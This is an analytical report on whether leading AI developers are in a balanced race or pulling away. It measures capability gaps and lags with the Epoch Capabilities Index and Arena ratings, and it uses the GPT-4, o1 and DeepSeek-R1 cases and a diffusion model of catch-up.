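# Whether the AI frontier is a balanced race or a runaway lead

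## What a balanced race and a runaway lead would look like

The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. According to the research organization Epoch AI, three American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) set every new high between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the summer of 2026. Other American companies, such as Meta and xAI, trail them, as do several Chinese ones, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. These developers may stay close to one another, or one or a few may pull permanently ahead.

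Whether the AI frontier is a balanced race or a runaway lead affects who will control very capable AI and how careful anyone can be in developing it. A developer with a large lead can stop to test its models, but one whose rival is a few weeks behind loses some of its lead with every pause. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from the objection that a country that restrains its AI industry may lose technological leadership to another.

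The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is any developer behind it. The leading group is the few developers whose best models are close to the frontier at the same time. In a balanced race, followers stay within a limited distance of the leader, and the leader can change. In a runaway lead, the leader's advantage keeps growing and followers cannot catch up.

That leaves three possible outcomes: one firm pulls away from everybody, a small group pulls away together while its members keep trading places, or the whole field stays close. The second is easy to misread because the race is balanced within the group while the group has a runaway lead over everyone else. Evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are level with each other doesn't show whether Moonshot can keep up with either.

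At any one moment, a field that will stay close can look the same as one in which a small group has just begun to pull away. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capability scale, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was nearer the frontier than at any time since February. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) scored about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. These results are consistent with either outcome. The outcomes differ in how the gaps between models change over time, and therefore in what causes those changes.

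### The forces on each side

Some forces speed the leader up. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so a good model helps to build a better one. For example, researchers testing a new design need fast kernels, the low-level code that runs operations efficiently on a chip, and a model that writes good kernels saves them time and money. More chips also help, because a company with twice as many can test two designs in the time its rival takes to test one. Secrecy keeps these gains inside the company. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

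Other forces, together called diffusion, carry the leader's advances to its rivals. A company publishes a paper on a training method, and engineers elsewhere try it the same week. A researcher who changes employers knows which experiments failed, even without taking any files. A start-up downloads an open-weight model and trains it further instead of starting from scratch. A developer buys ordinary access to a rival's model, asks it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Even a product launch with no technical details shows competitors that something can be done and roughly where to look.

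AI-assisted research and chips widen a lead only to the extent that the leader gets more out of them than followers do. Followers have AI models and chips too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, was at the frontier in writing kernels, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. And when a leader sells access to its best model, rivals can pay to do their research with the same model the leader's own staff use.

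### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard test with a numerical score) is a poor way to measure whether a lead is growing, because different models are evaluated on different tests, and a test no longer separates the best models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

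Each model has one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it has to gain about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing between models near 145, but nearly useless for models far above or below that level.

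Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), so a trend in ECI over time is a finding rather than a product of the method. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall in the informative range between 10% and 90%.

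The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point jump should in theory be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate, an eight-point gap would be about a threefold difference in task length.

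There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on small differences in score. The estimates are uncertain. Kimi K3's score of 157.33 has a 90% range about five points wide, which is equal to about four months of progress at the frontier. Scores also shift when new results come in and Epoch AI refits the whole index, which is presumably why Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 164 when GPT-6 Astra's first scores came out and at 166 in October. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra had the overall lead and a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, so for a while the two fields had different leaders.

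A model with a high ECI can also fall short of competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that topped the index in November 2026, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Turning points into months

The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower in points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Most public argument is about the lag, since "five months behind" is easier to grasp than "six points behind", but the lag is harder to measure. The frontier jumps when companies release models, so a follower's score almost never equals that of an earlier record-holder, and one has to decide what to match it with.

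Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33 in the data that Epoch AI used for a September analysis. That score is between those of two record-setting OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55, released on 5 March).

- Matching Kimi K3 to the next model above it gives a lag of 4.4 months. This flatters the follower, which has not reached that model's level.
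- Matching it to the next model below gives 5.3 months. This is harsh, since Kimi K3 has already passed that model.
- The remaining method is to fit a line through the records and ask when the line crossed the follower's score. Epoch AI's line, which begins with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year, crossed 157.33 around 10 February. That gives 5.1 months.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* did the same analysis in July, using a provisional score of 155.53 for Kimi K3. It placed the model between the same two neighbors and got the same lags of 4.37 and 5.29 months, but its fitted lines gave 6.08 months. A lag based on neighbors stays the same through small score revisions, then jumps by weeks when a revision moves the follower past a neighbor. A lag based on trend lines changes with every fraction of a point and depends on the choice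 of line, but it treats over- and underestimates alike and shows whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Its main weakness here is that a straight line smooths over sudden breaks, and a runaway lead might begin with one.

Changing the scale can affect the estimated lag more than changing the method. On the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with its neighbors.

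All of these lags are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The same analysis put Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, at about 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months. That is twice the backward-looking figure, and it is a forecast that could be wrong. Gan uses a third measure, catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop advancing and remain ahead. People who say "the gap" may mean any of these measures.

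The choice of method explains an apparent contradiction in Epoch AI's 2026 figures for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than in earlier years. But an earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace, gaining 8 points takes 6.4 months.

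Most of the missing time comes from a lenient rule for when a follower has caught up. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better. It tests significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. If the open model scores higher than an earlier record-holder in at least 5% of those refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as level with a rival even when its best-estimate score is lower.

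Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in that data set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which set the record on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On best estimates Kimi K2.6 had not reached Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag on release was five months. However, the two uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. If Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in just one refit in twenty, the lag is instead measured from the next record, on 11 December, and falls to 4.3 months or less.

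When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. What is left between 6 and 6.4 is small enough to come from rounding and from the difference between a staircase of releases and a smooth line. (At the September slope of 14 points a year, 8 points would be 6.9 months, and the 90% range on the gap itself runs from 7 to 11 points.)

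The four-month figure is a fair answer to the narrow question of how long ago the frontier became distinguishably better than the best open model. But under this rule, noisier scores produce a shorter lag, so the strict version seems safer for comparisons over time. Both figures may also be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

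### Why a gap can settle

A leader that moves faster than its followers need not get further and further ahead, because its advances spread to them through diffusion. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a compact equation for this. Gan writes about two countries and a possible pause in AI development, but the algebra works equally well for two companies.

The follower advances in two ways. It makes some progress through its own research, meaning the progress it would make without learning anything from the leader. It also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month through diffusion. That share is the diffusion rate, δ. So, month by month,

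change in gap = leader's speed − follower's own research − δ × gap

Suppose the gap is small. There is little to copy, diffusion contributes almost nothing, and the leader's extra speed widens the gap. As it widens, the follower has more to copy and moves faster. Eventually the monthly gain from copying equals the leader's extra speed, and the gap stops changing. Setting the change to zero gives the level at which this happens:

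resting gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) / δ

If the gap starts above this level, it shrinks, because copying narrows it faster than the leader's extra speed widens it. The gap approaches the same level whether it starts above or below it.

In an invented example, the leader gains 1.25 points a month, or 15 points a year, which is close to the real trend. The follower gains 0.25 points a month from its own research, and δ is 0.125, so diffusion closes an eighth of the gap each month. The resting gap is (1.25 − 0.25) / 0.125 = 8 points. The leader covers 8 points in 6.4 months, which is the calendar lag. At rest, the follower gains 0.25 points a month from its own research and 1 point from diffusion, which matches the leader's pace and keeps the gap at 8 points.

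If both speeds double, perhaps because AI has begun to do much of the research everywhere, the leader gains 2.5 points a month and the follower's own research yields 0.5. The resting gap becomes 2 / 0.125 = 16 points, but the lag is still 6.4 months because the leader now covers 16 points in the time it used to need for 8. The table adds two more invented cases.

| Invented case | Leader's speed (points a month) | Own research (points a month) | δ | Resting gap (points) | Calendar lag (months) |
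|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Both speeds double | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Only the leader's speed doubles | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 18 | 7.2 |
| Diffusion rate halves | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 16 | 12.8 |

Two of these cases end with the same 16-point gap. In one, everybody has sped up and the follower is no further behind in time than before. In the other, the leader has become twice as hard to learn from, and the follower is more than a year behind. The capability gap can therefore grow without the calendar lag growing.

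The real frontier has already gone through a change like this. Epoch AI estimates that it advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. A follower that stayed six months behind would have gone from 4 points behind to 7.5, so the leader would have seemed to be pulling away if the gap were measured only in points.

Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed shows what the lag depends on:

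resting lag = (1 − own research / leader's speed) / δ

Where the lag settles depends only on the ratio of the two speeds and the diffusion rate, δ. Even if the follower does no research of its own, the lag cannot settle above 1/δ, which is eight months in the starting case. However fast the leader moves, its lead in months can grow without limit only if diffusion keeps weakening.

A gap that grows in points while the lag in months stays constant is not necessarily harmless, because the two measures are relevant to different fears.

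Months are the right unit for measuring a lead if the worry is that followers will never catch up. Points matter more for judging what the leader could do before they catch up, since a rival 16 points behind for half a year has less chance of matching or checking the leader than one 8 points behind for just as long.

A growing lag doesn't prove a runaway lead either, because the lag takes time to reach its resting point. In the case where the diffusion rate halves, the lag grows from 6.4 months to 9.8 after one year and 11.4 after two, then levels off below 13. An observer in the first two years might well mistake this growth for a runaway lead.

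In the equation, diffusion slows as the gap closes and stops when the gap reaches zero, so copying can help a follower keep up but can never put it in front. Gan shows that the follower overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does and both programs run for long enough.

This analysis assumes that δ is fixed and that diffusion is proportional to the gap. Real leaders can lower δ by publishing less, guarding access to their AI models or keeping the best ones in-house, and a follower that knows how an advance works may still lack the chips to use it. Gan's own value for δ, about 0.106 a month, comes from fitting the mathematical model to judgments in a scenario exercise, not to data on actual developers.

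## How OpenAI lost its leads with GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI has at least twice moved clearly ahead of every other developer and then lost most of its lead. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. That model's lead came mainly from scale and engineering, and the main rivals took between nine and sixteen months to produce something comparable. OpenAI moved ahead again with o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, mainly because of a new way of training. DeepSeek came close to o1 about four months later.

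### GPT-4 and its rivals

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the best language model from any other developer scored 70.7% under the same conditions, and the best model tuned specially for the exam scored 75.2%.

Few of the methods known to have been used for GPT-4 were new. GPT-4 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted it using human feedback, and other researchers had already published both methods. The hard part was training a model so large that extensive trial and error was impractical. OpenAI's engineers trained a series of far smaller models, plotted how the models' prediction error fell as training compute rose, and extended the curve. They accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at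 most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI withheld other details, including the model's size, data, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety.

| Developer and model | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra (announced) | 6 December 2023 | 8.8 |
| Google, Gemini Ultra (open to the public) | 8 February 2024 | 10.9 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 11.7 |
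| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 |

Google's claim to have caught up first is the weakest of these. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, reported that Gemini Ultra beat the previous best result on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 90.0%. But the public could not use the model until two months later, when Hsiao (2024) announced its launch in *Bard becomes Gemini*. The MMLU score also depended on an unusual procedure. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains that the model wrote many solutions to each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Under the ordinary procedure it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Outsiders could test only the smaller Gemini Pro in December, and *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that it scored slightly lower on MMLU than OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 65.2%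 to 67.8%.

Anthropic has a better case for having overtaken GPT-4. When Claude 3 Opus came out, Willison (2024) observed in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores since its release. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that Opus scored 84.9% on a programming test, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4, and 50.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4.

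However, most of those GPT-4 scores were a year old, and OpenAI had since improved the model. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4* said that the November 2023 version beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. If so, Opus ranked between the original GPT-4 and the November version, and Anthropic was between four and twelve months behind.

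Meta took longest to match the original GPT-4, but by then it had nearly caught up with OpenAI's newer models too. In the human evaluations in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship from May. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the Llama model an ECI score of 128, the same as GPT-4o. Meta was about ten weeks behind OpenAI on that index, and anyone could download its model. The frontier rose only about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterward, which helped the followers catch up.

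By October 2024, the gap between GPT-4 and the rest was closing, according to *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), an annual survey of the field. *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the survey judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, xAI's Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B equal to GPT-4o or narrowly better on some benchmarks. Benaich added that o1 had just put OpenAI back on top, but questioned how long that would last.

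### The idea behind o1

A language model solves more problems when it is told to think step by step. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces this trick to a May 2022 paper. The resulting written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Prompting alone has a limit, because most of the human explanations a model learns from leave out the false starts and the checking.

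OpenAI trained o1 to produce better chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that earns a reward more likely. OpenAI has not published its procedure, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's.

1. Give a model that has already learned from a large body of text a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical answer.
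2. Have the model write several attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek used 16.
3. Reward each attempt that ends in the right answer. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer.)
4. Compare each attempt with the others on the same problem. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
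5. Adjust the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Then repeat with new problems.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model good enough to succeed some of the time.

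A model can learn to reason without being shown how. In DeepSeek's first run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it used words associated with checking and reconsidering five to seven times as often.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It gave benchmark scores, a few complete chains of thought from the preview model, and two graphs showing that accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each problem. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it assigned rewards or how much compute it used. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive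 advantage" and keeping the chains useful for safety monitoring.

### How close DeepSeek-R1 came

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights and a detailed paper. It built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, its general model from December 2024. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to that model. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on selected good outputs and other text, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

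The paper compares R1 with the o1 version of 17 December 2024. Both have scores on ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
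| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The first three rows became the usual evidence that R1 had caught up. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites those three pairs of scores but notes that o1 kept an edge elsewhere. The margins are tiny. On a 15-question AIME paper, 0.6 points is about a tenth of a question. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently.

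R1 and o1 each scored higher on five of the ten benchmarks, but R1's largest lead was 2.5 points, while o1 led by 8 points on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. R1 matched o1 at mathematics and self-contained programming problems, but not generally. DeepSeek had concentrated its training on those two areas, where a program can check the answer. Even the tie on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about reasoning, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% without comparable reasoning training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

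R1 appeared 130 days (4.3 months) after the o1 preview and 46 days (1.5 months) after OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. The longer figure is a better measure of the distance between the developers, while the shorter one is how long customers waited for a cheaper, open alternative to the finished product.

OpenAI's lead can reasonably be measured from September, although the preview was much weaker than R1 at mathematics, with 44.6% on AIME. OpenAI's announcement of the preview also gave scores for the unreleased full model, which already had 74.4% on AIME, a little below R1's eventual score, and 77.3% on GPQA, well above R1's. OpenAI therefore had a model of roughly R1's standard in those subjects at least four months before R1 came out.

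DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling at the time, but not to o3, which OpenAI had announced on 20 December 2024 with a score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1, and o3 itself on 16 April.

OpenAI's renewed lead was modest. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 State of AI Report, says that OpenAI's closed models kept their lead in reasoning, which the report itself called narrow. In April 2025, Stanford University's AI Index went further, finding that "no one has a clear lead," as Axios reported in *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025).

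### Why o1's lead was shorter

A follower could match o1 by adding a stage to a model it already had, whereas matching GPT-4 meant building the whole model, including a very large training run and the engineering to keep it stable. Training R1-Zero took about eight days on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took a little over three days more. Guo and colleagues put the total, including some data preparation, at $294,000 at rental prices. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the far larger cost of training V3, but a company that had already paid for those could try the idea within a couple of weeks.

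Losing its first lead therefore made it easier for OpenAI to lose its second. By late 2024, several developers had models about as good as GPT-4, which could solve some hard problems and so learn from the reward for correct answers. If OpenAI had developed o1 in the summer of 2023, its rivals would have had much less to build on.

### How the knowledge reached rivals

OpenAI's rivals may have caught up through diffusion or by making the same discoveries themselves, and the evidence for each route is uneven. (OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distillation.)

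Everyone could build on the same published research. Transformers, training on human feedback and methods for choosing the size of a training run were all public before GPT-4, and chain-of-thought prompting was public before o1. OpenAI's publications about the two models themselves mostly reported results. DeepSeek disclosed more in its paper, including the reward rules, the number of attempts per problem and even the learning rates. From January 2025, anyone building a reasoning model could start from that recipe.

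There is less evidence that OpenAI lost its leads through staff moves than is often assumed. Dario and Daniela Amodei worked at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic (Beebom, *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra*, 2024), and their experience of training large models presumably helped. But Anthropic dates from 2021, so its founders cannot have taken the finished recipe for GPT-4 with them. Kahn's article reports that Mira Murati, until recently OpenAI's chief technology officer, was trying to recruit its employees in October 2024, and that OpenAI had hired a leading researcher from Microsoft. Those moves came too late to explain the loss of GPT-4's lead, and neither has any known connection to R1. DeepSeek has also lost staff, as its paper marks five contributors as having left.

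Independent work is the best-documented way that other labs caught up with o1. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with reinforcement learning as a long-standing goal of many leading labs. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic's models were already producing some reasoning hidden from users before o1 appeared, though OpenAI took the technique much further. DeepSeek had published its algorithm, which compares attempts within a group, by February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview.

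OpenAI's announcement probably still helped DeepSeek. Before September 2024, developers could not know whether spending heavily on reinforcement learning would work. OpenAI's two graphs then showed that accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning, so a research team could drop other projects and persist through early failures. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with DeepSeek releasing much the same model anyway, and Guo and colleagues do not say when they began.

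The distinction affects what R1's quick arrival shows about diffusion. Gan's equation counts independent discovery as the follower's own research, not as diffusion. If DeepSeek was already most of the way to R1, the four-month gap reflects the quality of its research more than how fast OpenAI's advances spread, and greater secrecy at OpenAI would have delayed R1 very little.

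## User-vote ratings and the crowded top of the leaderboard

Beyond the cases of GPT-4 and o1, the broadest statistical evidence that followers catch up comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where people compare AI models' answers. It has rated hundreds of models since 2023, and the margins between the best of them have shrunk a great deal. How much this shows about capability depends on what voters can judge.

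### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with a method called the Bradley–Terry model. As Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, explain, it gives each AI model one score, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds that one model beats the other. Arena uses the rating scale from chess, on which a 400-point difference means ten-to-one odds. So

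chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a rival model in place of a benchmark. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

A 39-point advantage gives a model odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, which is 56% of the vote. In the 2024 data that Bakshi and colleagues studied, voters named no winner in about 35% of comparisons between different companies' models. At that rate, counting a draw as half a win, 56% means winning 38 comparisons in 100, losing 27 and drawing the rest.

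Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the top model's Arena rating was 12% higher than the tenth model's in early 2024 and 5% higher in early 2025. It called the frontier "increasingly crowded", as Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503), was rated 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464). It concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

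These percentages are meaningless because Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any predicted vote, but it would shrink the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%. The 2026 report gives the 49-point margin between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, presumably because one figure divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

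The convergence still appears when the ratings are converted into votes. If the tenth model's rating was between 1,100 and 1,350, a 12% gap is 130 to 160 points and a 5% gap is 55 to 70. The leader's share of the vote against the tenth model therefore fell from roughly 70% to a little under 60%. The table shows the conversion for some other margins.

| Margin on Arena | Points | Leader's share of the vote |
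|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, early 2023 | 205 | 76% |
| Anthropic over OpenAI, March 2026 | 22 | 53% |
| Best American over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 39 | 56% |
| Best American over best Chinese model, early August 2026 | 13 | 52% |
| First over tenth model, November 2026 | 26 | 54% |

The August figure comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly leaderboard summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By late November, according to 凤凰网, the American lead was back to 39 points. Because the margin tripled in under four months, it is a poor basis for declaring the gap closed.

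### How crowded the top has become

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, give the most thorough account of the crowding. They followed 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, using Arena's separate ratings for eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's margin fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. (Unlike the AI Index's figures, these are percentages of a difference in points, so they do mean something.)

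Part of the fall comes from the growth of the field. Arena's log up to August 2024 contained 129 models, less than a third of the number in the later data, so the 50th-ranked model was somewhere in the middle of the field in 2024 but fairly near the top in 2026. Even if the best and worst models had stayed as far apart as before, adding more models between them would have brought the 50th closer to the top model's rating. Companies also enter several versions of their models. In November 2026, Anthropic had six of the top ten, Google three and Meta one.

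Raman and colleagues still found crowding when they counted developers instead of models, which removes the problem of multiple versions. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. These developers still have different strengths. Relative to their overall strength, for example, Anthropic's models were consistently weaker in the English category, and those of the Canadian company Cohere were consistently stronger in creative writing.

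People have also spread their use over more models. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. They calculated the "effective number" of developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as 4, but one with 85% and three with 5% each count as about 1.4. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number rose 2.7-fold, and the same measure for models rose 2.4-fold. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic.

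That is weak evidence of equal capability. The band is wide, since the leader wins 70% of the vote against a model 150 points behind. Many users also choose a model for its price. In September 2026, Arena listed GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 31 points below Claude Fable 5 at about one two-hundredth of the price. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, and software chooses the model for some of its requests.

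### The catch-up coefficient

Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model with a newer one. For each category they calculated the gap, which is the best rival's rating minus the old model's, and the improvement from the old model to the new one. They then fitted this equation:

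improvement = developer's usual gain in that category + all developers' usual gain in that category and quarter + β × gap + error

The estimate of β was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. A developer that was 10 points further behind than usual improved by 4.8 points more than usual. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

The equation compares each developer with its own average, so a coefficient of 0.48 does not mean that followers close half the gap with every release. A developer could stay about 100 points behind for years and still produce that coefficient, as long as it recovered from its worst spells.

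Errors in the ratings could also create a false catch-up effect. If chance variation in the votes leaves an old model's rating 5 points too low, its gap and its successor's improvement both look 5 points too large. Raman and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

- They subtracted the effect expected from Arena's published error margins. The coefficient fell only from 0.487 to 0.480.
- They split 116,257 votes at random into halves and rated the same models separately on each half. Any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be noise. It produced a false coefficient of about 0.10, far below 0.48, although these votes came from only four months of 2025 and covered three of the eight categories.

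Noise in the votes therefore cannot explain most of the result, but the way each developer's average is calculated may inflate the coefficient. Each average rests on about nine releases, including the later ones. Even if ratings changed at random, a developer would tend to gain more than usual after a release below its own average and less after one above it. The checks do not account for this, so the true coefficient may be well below 0.48.

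These data also show little sign that followers were copying the leader. Raman and colleagues separated the gap into the developer's own weakness and the rival's strength. If a follower made up 48% of any gap, each extra point on the rival's rating should have added 0.48 points to the rating of the follower's next model. The estimate was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12. Developers improved most in the categories where they were weak, whether or not a rival was unusually strong there. However, this test would miss an advance that spread to everybody within a quarter, because it removes gains shared by all developers.

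### When catch-up leads to convergence

Raman and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which developers invest in different skills to win as many comparisons as possible. In the model, the gaps between developers shrink to zero if two conditions hold. First, the returns to investment diminish until further effort produces almost no progress. Second, improvement is concentrated where the gaps are, so that in each period followers gain at least a fixed share of the distance they are behind.

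The model also gives conditions under which followers will gain that share. The most important is that a developer trailing in some skill can still improve at it, with more room to improve the further behind it is. This is plausible for a follower that has not yet tried methods known to work elsewhere.

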